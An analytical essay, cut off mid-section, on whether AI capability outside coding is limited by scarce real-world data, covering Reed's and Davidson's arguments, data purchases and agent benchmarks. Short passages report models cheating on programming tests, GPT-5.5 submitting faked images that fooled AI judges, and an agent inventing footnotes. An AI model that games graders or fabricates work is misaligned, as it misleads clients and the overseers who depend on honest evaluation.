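Unlike company records, an environment provides a very large number of attempts with an immediate result for each, but it leaves out most of the people involved in the work. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* criticises environments because they lacked standard tools and most did not let a model work with more than two others at once. Barber and Denain report fast growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A program can check within seconds whether an agent updated the right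 record, but it can't check whether a reorganisation was wise. Someone would have to write a rubric for that, and the rubric would be a proxy reward. The developer would fill a gap in the data but have to rely on a doubtful score, and Barber and Denain's interviewees already name reward hacking as a chief concern.

Another approach is to pay experts to do the work again. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Each of them builds one model a week, according to The Decoder's *Bloomberg: OpenAI trains AI to take on junior banking tasks*. This gives OpenAI high-quality work and, if it also captures the steps, data on parts of the job that existing records leave out. But because these are exercises rather than real deals,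 no client changes the terms at the last minute, and nobody finds out whether the forecasts were right.

Companies that supply experts have grown large because of this demand. By mid-2026 Mercor, a marketplace for people with professional credentials, reportedly had gross revenue of roughly $2 billion a year, and its competitor Surge AI had about $1 billion. Forethought warns that such figures considerably overstate how much top expertise goes into training, because they include the platforms' margins, ordinary piecework and customers other than AI labs. Even buyers with enough money can't always find the experts they need. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments that train models to resist malicious instructions, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world", meaning people skilled at attacking such systems.

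### Buying the archives of dead companies

In 2026, buyers sought the records themselves. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, began selling their data in April and has since handled over 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder got about $25,000 for his code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for files and messages. Brokers have also approached companies directly, with offers of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). But the founder of Warmly, a startup then about to be acquired, refused up to $300,000 from Mercor, 科创板日报 reports.

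In the best-known purchase, Google won the August 2026 bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal data, bidding $10 million against Mercor's $7.5 million. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) lists the contents as about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, along with project documents, audits and financial databases. SmarterArticles reports that a November court filing put the number of emails at about 1.9 billion. A judge approved the sale on November 17.

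Google is therefore paying less than two cents a message. The same $10 million could buy 5,000 to 50,000 practice tasks at the usual prices. The difference is a sign that useful lessons are sparse in ordinary office correspondence, though a bankrupt seller with few bidders can't expect to get full value.

The archive covers daily coordination in a large company, which almost no public text does. It also includes billions of flight pricing records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google buys Spirit Airlines data for AI training for just $10 million*. If those records can be matched with ticket sales, they could be very good training data, because an airline repeatedly changes fares and sees the effect of each change within days. But the archive contains only one result about how to run an airline, which is that Spirit went bankrupt.

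Some of the most instructive records are also missing. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that Google agreed to leave out health, safety and disciplinary records after the flight attendants' union objected. Privacy is a good reason to omit them, but an airline's managers make many of their hardest decisions about safety and discipline. A third party will also remove personal details, and depending on how it does this, a model may be unable to tell who had the authority to approve what.

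Another defect of SimpleClosure's archives is that they come from startups that were winding down. A developer with data only from failed companies can't tell which habits caused the failures, because successful companies may have had the same habits. Barber and Denain describe the equivalent problem in reinforcement learning, where a task that every attempt fails provides no signal about which approach is better. A model can still learn smaller skills from the archives, such as fixing a fault or planning a product launch, because failed companies often succeeded at these.

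It is unclear how much any of this improves a model. According to Newsroom America's summary, no company has released tests comparing training on real company data with the alternatives. The prices are therefore evidence of what buyers hope for rather than of measured improvement.

Some buyers use the archives to build simulated workplaces where agents can practise. Surge AI does this, and a company called micro1 sells labs a mock holding company where agents can manage calendars and handle financial services, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. An agent can act in these environments and receive a score, which it can't do with the old messages alone. But an archive contains only people's replies to what employees actually wrote. If the agent offers an angry customer half the refund that the employee offered, the archive doesn't contain the customer's reply to that offer, so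 whoever builds the environment has to make one up.

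## The argument that self-improving AI would stall, and whether skill needs practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed considers AI systems that try to become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at almost everything, while largely cut off from the rest of the economy. He grants that they might take over AI research and raise their own test scores quickly, but he doesn't think they would get good at most other work. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

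1. Practice is the only way to become skilled at most things, for people and machines alike.
2. For most things, AI companies don't have the data that such practice would require.
3. Better sample efficiency can't fix this, because in most cases the relevant data don't exist at all.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't fix it either. AI researchers in a data centre can't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and some of the data come into being only when people in a market make choices.
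5. So in most fields other than coding, the data for superintelligence will arrive only as companies deploy AI throughout the economy.

The list rests on Reed's stronger claim that it is impossible to get good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that the only source is "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". Serial time means that if a result takes five years to appear, running more copies of a model won't make it appear sooner.

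### What Reed concedes, and which forecasts he opposes

Reed does not say that superintelligence is impossible, and he thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years. He accepts that current AI could help people design better drones faster, but doubts that a future model could design a better one without advice from the front line or crashed prototypes to learn from. He exempts coding and some marketing, communications and legal work, because an AI company is its own customer for these. He also allows that a company might skip deployment by building its own factories and hiring workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, though he expects this to be slow and expensive.

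He calls his claim about missing data partly a guess, says he may be mischaracterising reinforcement learning, and tells readers to discount the essay because he would welcome its conclusion. The argument was essentially unchanged when Reed recorded a narration of the essay in August 2026.

He credits Herbie Bradley and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel with versions of the same view. Bradley warns against modelling an AI company as a black box that can improve without depending on anything outside it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expects most improvement beyond human-level AI to come from experience on the job. Copies of a model would work in different firms and feed what they learned back into a shared model. Patel still expects AI that can learn like a person within a decade or two.

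Reed opposes forecasts in which automated AI research quickly delivers everything else. One of his targets is Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gives a chance of at least 60% that AI systems will be able to do AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Reed could accept that number and still reject the claim that everything else would quickly follow. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, does include that claim, since automated coding leads within a year to systems better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Reed also names Leopold Aschenbrenner, who envisions automated researchers improving their algorithms until they can solve robotics and drone warfare, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into a decade.

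### Does the conclusion follow?

The conclusion doesn't quite follow as written, because two groups can each include most tasks but share only a minority of them. Suppose that 60% of tasks need practice and that AI companies lack data for 60%. As few as 20% of tasks might be in both groups. If the data are completely absent for 60% of the tasks where companies lack them, that is only 36% of all tasks, and it's possible that none of these need practice.

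Reed presumably means that the same tasks are in every group. That is plausible for organisational tasks, which are hard to learn from books and leave poor records, but the overlap has to be argued case by case.

Reed's wording also shifts, from "most things" in the numbered list to "the things that matter" in the heading of the passage that defends it, and then to "tasks-of-interest" and economically interesting tasks in the text beneath. The difference affects the conclusion. If AI companies had no useful data for 90% of occupations but plenty for chip design, drug discovery and cyberattacks, Reed would be right about most tasks and the world could still change very quickly. A single task that AI can't master is enough to refute a forecast about "every cognitive task", but to show that automated research would not transform the world quickly, he needs AI to fail at most of the tasks that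 could transform it. He offers only three examples, though they are good ones: curing Alzheimer's, designing mosquito-sized drones and managing a Fortune 500 company.

The last step of the argument also has a gap. If a skill does require real-world data, it might take a purchased archive, a hundred hired experts, a trial in twenty firms or years of deployment in millions. Reed's conclusion is about the far end of this range, but his premises establish only that some data is needed. Tom Davidson's reply, published by Forethought, criticizes this step. Reed also gives no figure for "rapidly", so a delay of either one year or fifteen would fit his conclusion.

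### How far skill spreads from what a learner has practised

Whether skill needs practice depends on what counts as practice. A support manager who has never handled a product recall will probably handle her first one passably, because she has dealt with angry customers, late suppliers and nervous lawyers. If that experience counts, the premise is almost certainly true, but language models have a great deal of related experience too, so it is no longer obvious that AI companies lack the data. If only earlier recalls count, the data are scarce, but the premise is false, since people do new things reasonably well every day. Reed needs an intermediate claim, that skill transfers only to tasks close to those a learner has practised and that the important tasks are not close enough.

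Reed's main evidence is that AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged". Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but were nowhere near able to practise law, and they lost at tic-tac-toe. Reed reasons that if progress came from one general ability, skills would rise more or less together. He attributes the unevenness mainly to what the training data happened to contain.

The earlier examples are dated, but AI models' abilities are still uneven. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds areas where it is much worse than people, though simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain these gaps. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested new models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including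 finance, law and chip design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, a field with more practice material than almost any other.

That last result doesn't fit well with a simple version of Reed's explanation. Models may also lack some general component, such as good vision or the ability to check their own work, which weakens them at dozens of tasks. More practice at each task would then help only slowly, while fixing the component would improve many tasks at once. Uneven performance shows that skill doesn't spread perfectly, which is also true of people, but it doesn't show how far skill spreads.

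Reed's other evidence is how developers add skills to models. He quotes Zhengdong Wang's observation that each increase in scale used to bring several new capabilities at once, whereas researchers now work to unlock each one. Patel argues from the same observation that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, it is pointless to pay companies to build environments that teach them to use Excel, and if they won't, human-like AI is not close. He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the billions spent on experts' worked examples to the old "expert systems", programs hand-coded with specialists' reasoning.

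The spending is weaker evidence than it looks. A firm may send even a very quick learner on an Excel course to get results sooner, and an AI company has more reason to do so because every copy of the model keeps what one copy learned. Patel accepts this objection for common tools such as web browsers, but argues that most jobs depend on details specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained for that. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worthwhile to run separate training for how one laboratory prepares its slides and then for the next small task, while a human assistant would learn both from a few corrections.

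### Amodei's analogy with text prediction

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning will generalise as text prediction did. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel asked him why developers need so many environments if their models are close to learning like people. Amodei answered by describing two of OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text (fan fiction, as he remembers it), and getting better at that text didn't help much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression.

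He says that reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. Developers buy a broad range of environments in the hope that the model will generalise, rather than to teach it every skill. He says that skills already carry over substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

Reed complains that Amodei's answers keep returning to a weak analogy. The analogy does at least yield the prediction that transfer should grow with the range of practised tasks. There is also money to widen that range, since the yearly budget Anthropic had reportedly discussed would buy at least 500,000 tasks, even at the top of the usual price range that Barber and Denain report.

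Web text is broad because millions of people wrote about whatever interested them, and a model could learn from all of it by predicting the next word. A collection of graded tasks is harder to make broad, because it can include only tasks that somebody can write a grader for. Amodei gives 90% odds that within ten years there will be what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but he admits to fundamental uncertainty about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Running a company for five years is also hard to verify.

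Evidence on transfer from reinforcement learning is mixed. Patel cites Toby Ord's estimate that total computing for reinforcement learning would have to grow about a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which would make it a compute-intensive route to general ability. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 critique of *AI 2027*, concludes that researchers mostly solve the domains they focus on and that generalisation happens only sometimes. It gives the example of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers found while building it that a small set of synthetic data about following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. The critique calls this a lucky find.

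In the coding experiments at Anthropic described earlier, a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave elsewhere. This is another example of transfer, although an unwelcome one. It shows that a bad habit can spread to other tasks, but not whether skill at negotiating a budget would.

### Freelance projects

Paid freelance work is a good test of transfer because most of it is neither mathematics nor code. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through Upwork, including architecture, animation, product design, audio production and data analysis. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

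In October 2025 hardly any client would have. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and many of the failures were basic. Judges marked 46% of the submissions as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as corrupted, and one kind of failure was an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. The record has since risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed acceptably |
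|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, as reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The November figure comes from Anthropic's Fable 5.2 announcement, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

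Better models are only part of the explanation. By July, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. Small gains in reliability can also produce large jumps in a score like this. If a project had 20 steps that all had to succeed, an agent that got each step right 83% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects, while 96% reliability per step would raise that to about 44%.

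Even so, this is a serious problem for anyone who expected AI to stay bad at most things outside coding. Reed can reply that freelance projects are better recorded than most work because they leave behind a brief and a finished file. He can also point out that Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, jobs that require teamwork, such as project management, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Those are the features that make a task organisational. They excluded this work for practical reasons, and they warn that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at it.

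A finding in the July update supports Reed more directly. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with AI ones. According to 新智元, AI judges calibrated on older models overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. GPT-5.5's real success rate was 6.3%, so an isolated data centre that relied on such a judge would have recorded nearly 19%. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model could detect the fakery. This is an extremal failure, because the judges' accuracy on the models people had checked them on did not carry over to newer ones.

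However, the AI judges did rank the models in roughly the right order. A data centre that used them only to choose between candidates would mostly have chosen well, but it would have badly overestimated its progress. The experiments on reward models give reason to doubt that the ranking would stay roughly right under much harder optimisation against the judges.

### Office work

Results are less impressive in office work, which is closer to the tasks Reed has in mind. By early 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which tests models on realistic, clearly specified tasks from many professions. At about the same time, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) tested current agents on three parts of researcher Anson Ho's job. Ho asked them to build a working web version of an economic model, write an article about a set of survey results, and transfer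 a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The web page worked but gave wrong predictions. The article on the survey still had so many small errors after about forty comments that Ho would have preferred to start again. In the transfer, which is about two hours of tedious work for Ho, the agent invented footnotes.

Epoch AI then built a larger test from its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. This score doesn't measure how much of the work was usable, since a report that meets two-thirds of an employer's requirements may need so much repair that it saves no time. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the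 two newer models and four others. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

In the newest test, reported in EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days with company rules to follow and responsibilities that changed. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. By the same arithmetic as before, 20 steps at 98% reliability give a completion rate of about 67%, and at 92% about 19%, so the gap in reliability per step between the best model and the rest may be smaller than the scores suggest.

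These tests suggest that today's best models can do much of the work in an office job but are still not as reliable as a dependable colleague. None of the tests measures whether a department is better off a year later. They cover the tasks that make up a manager's week, but give little evidence of how well a model judges which tasks are worth doing.

### Telling generalisation from practice

The gains might mean that models are becoming more capable in general, or that developers have trained them on similar tasks. Interconnects describes such training as routine. Laboratories pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that look practically identical to the test questions, though they don't train on the questions themselves.

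Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, which guards against leaks, but a developer could still buy similar projects. They paid freelancers an average of $41 for a sample of past work. At that price, ten thousand similar projects would cost about $410,000, a small sum for a large AI company.

Evidence from games is ambiguous in the same way. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models took only six months to go from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game about building a deck of cards, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Dominion, which Reed uses to show that a model can write good advice but play badly, is also about building a deck. The win rate doesn't show whether the models played Slay the Spire in training. The result counts heavily against Reed if they improved without playing it, but supports him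 if a developer let them play it thousands of times.

An AI company could run a randomised experiment to measure how much practice at some kinds of work improves a model at others. It would train a model by reinforcement learning on twenty kinds of office work, chosen at random from forty, and remove anything resembling the other twenty from the training data. Human judges would grade the model's work on new projects of all forty kinds, before and after training. Suppose its score rises from 10% to 50% on the practised kinds and from 10% to 20% on the others. The unpractised kinds gained 10 points to the practised kinds' 40, so a quarter of the improvement carried over.

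The company would then repeat the experiment with five, ten and thirty practised kinds of task. The share of skill carried over should rise as practice becomes broader if Amodei's analogy is right, and stay low if Reed's premise is right. The company should also record how closely each unpractised kind resembles the nearest practised one, because skill at video editing might carry over easily to audio editing but hardly at all to negotiating with a supplier.

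Judging would be affordable, at about 460 hours for one round of the experiment. This assumes ten projects of each kind, three judges for each submission, and the 11.4 minutes that Mazeika and colleagues' judges took on average. The training runs would cost far more, and only the developer can run them, because outsiders don't know what a model has practised.

Outsiders can run a cruder test. Ho suggests that people in many occupations try new models on their own tasks, as he did. A developer is unlikely to have trained its models on one particular office's procedures, so if scores on such tasks rise as fast as scores on public benchmarks, generalisation becomes the better explanation for the gains. The testers would have to keep their tasks private and reuse them with each new model. Even then, the results would cover only tasks that one person can judge in an afternoon.

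### Mathematics as the checkable case

Mathematics is a different test, because a system can check within the data centre whether it has succeeded. Clark, in *Import AI 480*, reports that Physical Superintelligence, an AI science startup, used a largely automated process to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. Something similar seems to be happening in theoretical physics, where researchers can check much of their work by calculation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in that field.

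The conjecture was solved even though no archive contained a proof of it before 2026. The systems started from mathematical text, then could propose a step, check it and try again. A program such as Lean can check formal proofs. If the proxy M is whether Lean accepts a proof and the goal G is whether the stated theorem is true, the two agree almost perfectly, and optimising harder for M produces more true theorems. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and that the theorem is worth proving.

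This contradicts Reed's claim that problems come only from interaction with the real world, since a data centre can produce new mathematical problems indefinitely and check its answers to them. He could add mathematics to his list of exceptions, alongside coding, without changing anything he says about companies, but he would need to restate the premise about practice. A learner needs repeated attempts and a reliable way to tell good ones from bad, and the outside world matters because, for many tasks, only it provides a way to tell.

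His conclusion would still be in doubt if skill at mathematical proofs spread to everything else. Some of it probably spreads, because a model that has learned to find mistakes in its own proofs should be better at finding them in a budget. But the spread is incomplete even between neighbouring fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. The differences are small, and both models are very good at both subjects, but programming is about as close to mathematics as any paid work gets, and it also has automatic checks. Planning a reorganisation is further from mathematics and lacks such checks. A model can check the plan's arithmetic, but not whether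 the engineers will stay.

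## Whether faster learning can replace missing data

A new employee can become good at a job without studying the records of a thousand earlier careers. If an AI system could learn from as few examples as a person does, the shortage of data about most work would matter much less. In a piece Forethought published in September 2026, Tom Davidson argues that missing data will slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, mainly because he expects AI researchers inside a data centre to invent such a system.

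Davidson divides the future into three phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research, meaning a company would progress about as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The second phase is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI gets much better at AI research, though perhaps not at much else. In the third, AI systems learn thousands of other jobs from data about those jobs.

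He therefore agrees with Reed that a system fresh from the data centre would not yet know how to run a Fortune 500 company. He also accepts that missing data could significantly delay the first phase, because few records show how good researchers decide which ideas to pursue. But he disputes that the third phase has to be long.

Reed answers that efficiency can't help a learner with no relevant data. That is true of a system that has to be an expert when it leaves the data centre, but Davidson's learner would start a job with little data and gather more as it worked, as an apprentice does. He thinks companies could collect enough within months. Reed's stronger answer is that AI researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether they had built a good learner.

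### Why a learning method might transfer when a trained network doesn't

Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the procedure that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's training procedure can train a network to master either game. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was first used to process text but also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it to learn string theory. Davidson therefore argues that the weak transfer critics see in language models is little evidence of how well a new learning method would transfer.

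The distinction is correct and important, but the first two examples prove less than Davidson needs. AlphaZero moves easily between games that a computer can simulate perfectly and that end with a clear result, but it can't learn a job that lacks both features. The Transformer works on images, but it needed a great many of them to learn from. Davidson needs to show that the ability to learn from little data transfers to new fields, and a method can transfer to a new field while still needing a lot of data there.

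Davidson's best example is human learning, because people do learn quickly in fields that evolution never selected for. This proves that such a learner is possible. It is less clear whether AI companies could find one in a data centre, since evolution tested its candidates in the real world, among other people, for a very long time. Davidson replies that the companies would have an advantage, because evolution did not select for the ability to do physics, while they could aim for transfer to new fields, measure it, and try again.

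### Testing a learner inside the data centre

He proposes that they develop a learning method on some digital tasks, test how well it learns other digital tasks and a few real ones, and repeat until they find a method that transfers well. For example, they might develop it on mathematics and programming, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a convoluted government IT system. He argues that if it copes with gaps this wide, it will probably also cope with the gap between digital work and the rest of the economy.

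Reed doubts that anyone could compare learning methods this way without "a real problem set". His objection holds only if some methods learn equally fast on every digital task the researchers can devise but at very different speeds in the real world. A method that credits a good result to whatever it did just beforehand would do very well in a game with instant scoring, but would learn nonsense in a company where the results of a decision arrive two years later. Researchers who thought of this could test for it by building digital tasks with late and noisy scores. Differences between digital tasks and the real world are more dangerous when nobody thinks of them or when they depend on how people react to the learner.

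The held-out tasks are a proxy, and repeating the cycle optimises for performance on them. Suppose the AI researchers try 1,000 learning methods and keep the one that learns the held-out digital tasks fastest. If speed on digital tasks and speed on real ones both follow a bell curve across methods, with some correlation, the winner is about 3.24 standard deviations above average on the digital tasks. On real tasks, it is on average 2.6 above if the correlation is 0.8, but only 1.6 above if the correlation is 0.5.

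A few real trials help a lot. With a correlation of 0.5, if a company took the ten best methods on digital tasks and accurately measured how fast each learned real ones, it could expect the best of them to be about 2.7 above average, close to the 3.2 that perfect knowledge would give. This supports Davidson's plan, which includes some real tasks. But while a company could learn within weeks whether a method picks up bookkeeping or the control of a robot arm, it might have to wait years to learn whether the method picks up the judgement to run a firm.

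### How much faster learning would have to become

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words or word fragments by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is about 50,000 to a million times as many.

Larger models learn more from each example, so one might hope that size would close the gap. Patel argues from a standard formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, that it can't. The law gives a model's prediction error as

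L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants. The published exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. When a developer divides a computing budget between N and D in the best way, the parameter term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term altogether, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size with no increase in error. That reduces the data required by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is only about 8.5. If the formula holds, nearly all of the gap has to close by some other means.

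Davidson suggests several ways AI might learn from less data. Researchers might find better algorithms for training from scratch, though he is unsure that these would match human learning. They might find an entirely new approach, or have AI systems expand a little real data into a lot of synthetic data. He finds in-context learning most promising, in which a model picks up a skill from material in its input without changing its parameters. It already needs far fewer examples than training does. But he thinks that to support months of learning on the job, it would have to let a model build on its own internal representations as well as on written words.

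*The next paradigm* sets out the optimists' version of this idea. Training may be a million times less efficient than human learning, but a company spreads its one-time cost over billions of sessions, so the important measure is how fast the model learns within a session. The evidence from mid-2026 was discouraging on that measure. In July, Mantell and Stewart reported on a test built around a complex board game, which suggested that AI struggles to learn from its own attempts.

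### Two slowdowns that Davidson grants

Davidson expects two shortages of data to slow the intelligence explosion itself. The first is of data better than human work. Developers now improve their data mostly by extracting skill that already exists in good text, experts' demonstrations or finished software. Once models surpass the best experts, no such skill is left to extract, and AI systems would have to construct better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem at length and then training a successor to reach the same answer quickly.

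Getting data above the human level is harder but not impossible, because setting a problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. An expert can already write a programming task that no person could complete, and a model that passes the tests has produced data above the human level. Davidson also notes that in many fields the data have been approaching the human level for some time. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the added difficulty probably has only a small effect.

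He calls the other slowdown a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, answers and programs about it. When AI systems invent its replacement, no such writing will exist. They could write a paper on it and add that to the next model's training data, but models that learn slowly need to see a concept in thousands of varied settings. An AI system might therefore be worse than people at using the techniques it invented, even if it matches them on the ones it inherited. It could generate the missing tutorials and practice tasks itself, but that takes time and computing power.

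A reader of the essay raised a harder version of this problem. Good research depends on judging which ideas are promising, and because the research frontier keeps moving, that judgement has to come from a few recent results. If so, AI may need to learn about as efficiently as people before an intelligence explosion can start, and then the explosion can't be what produces that efficiency. Davidson partly allows for this, since he expects people to keep doing work that has little data until quite late. But if there is a lot of such work, his second phase looks less like an explosion.

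### Is the handicap the same at every step?

Davidson argues that these shortages delay progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose AI would take 4 months without them to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first. He would be surprised if the two slowdowns together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

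The arithmetic depends on an equal handicap at both steps. Davidson's reason for expecting one is that neither step can draw on a stock of superhuman data, and every new technique arrives without a body of writing. The table adds a third step to his example, again four times as fast as the one before, and tries other assumptions:

| Assumption | Step 1 (months) | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
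| No handicap | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| The factor starts at 1.5 and triples each step | 6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| The factor starts at 1.5 and grows fivefold each step | 6 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Every step takes 2 months longer | 6 | 3 | 2.25 |

If each step would otherwise be s times as fast as the one before, and the handicap grows by a factor of g each time, each step takes g/s times as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates as long as g is less than s, even if the handicap keeps growing. In Davidson's example, where s is 4, the handicap could triple at every step without stopping the acceleration. But he chose that figure only as an illustration. If s were just 1.2, a handicap that grew by a quarter each time would make each step take longer than the last.

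There are reasons to expect some growth. A model slightly better than the best experts can still learn a lot from their work, but much less once it is far beyond them. New techniques may build on earlier ones that also lack a human literature. Errors in the tests could also accumulate if each generation relies on graders that the previous one built and nobody outside has checked. But both handicaps should shrink as AI gets better at learning from few examples, and Davidson expects the paradigm tax to disappear once AI learns as efficiently as people. Growth for a few steps followed by decline seems at least as likely as his constant factor.

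The last row of the table is a more serious problem for Davidson. If every step includes a two-month wait for an outside result, speeding up the rest of the work can never bring a step below two months. The wait barely matters at first but eventually takes up nearly all the time. Reed's emphasis on "serial time" fits this case well. Davidson can reply that AI research, unlike most work, seldom needs to wait for the outside world, because AI companies can run their experiments in their own data centres.

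*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) gives another reason why later steps could be harder. In this model, agents quickly find the improvements within their reach, then stall until they get stronger models or better tools. In one example, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Those 20 have already been made, so the next agent has to be more capable to find others. An intelligence explosion requires each round of improvements to make the agents capable enough to find the next round.

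### Better algorithms or better data?

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually extrapolate from how quickly developers have reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers often call this reduction "algorithmic progress", but Anson Ho prefers "software progress" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because better data can also produce it. Beren Millidge goes further in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), attributing a large fraction of recent gains to data. He finds few true algorithmic changes that had a massive effect. The main one is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which depends on having the right tasks.

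*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that separated the effects of model design and data. It compared switching from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a much newer open model, with switching from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of web pages, to a larger and far better filtered collection from 2025. On a naive reading of the results, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from collecting and filtering data.

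But small experiments can undervalue algorithms that help only in large models. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the innovations it tested gave small gains that didn't depend on model size and together amounted to less than tenfold. Most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency came from innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computing used.

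That finding doesn't help Davidson's argument, because computing power hardly grows in a software intelligence explosion. He measures whether an explosion is likely by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If algorithmic progress would have been half as fast with constant computing power, r must also be halved, so an estimate of 1.6 becomes 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. Davidson accepts that this could "very plausibly" block an explosion, but classes it as a shortage of computing power rather than of data. That classification is fair, but it doesn't affect whether an explosion will happen.

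The evidence about data helps Reed in a more limited way. AI systems can filter data themselves, so gains from filtering could continue inside a data centre for a while. But a filter only selects from what people have written, so it can't add a skill that nobody recorded. More importantly, the measured gains are mostly savings in computing power, which cleaner data can produce without making a model better at learning from little data. Davidson himself says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. Without an established trend in sample efficiency, which his third phase depends on, his forecast rests on the expectation that AI researchers will invent something new.

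### Can AI invent a better way to learn?

Epoch AI tested something close to this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models were each given 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access.

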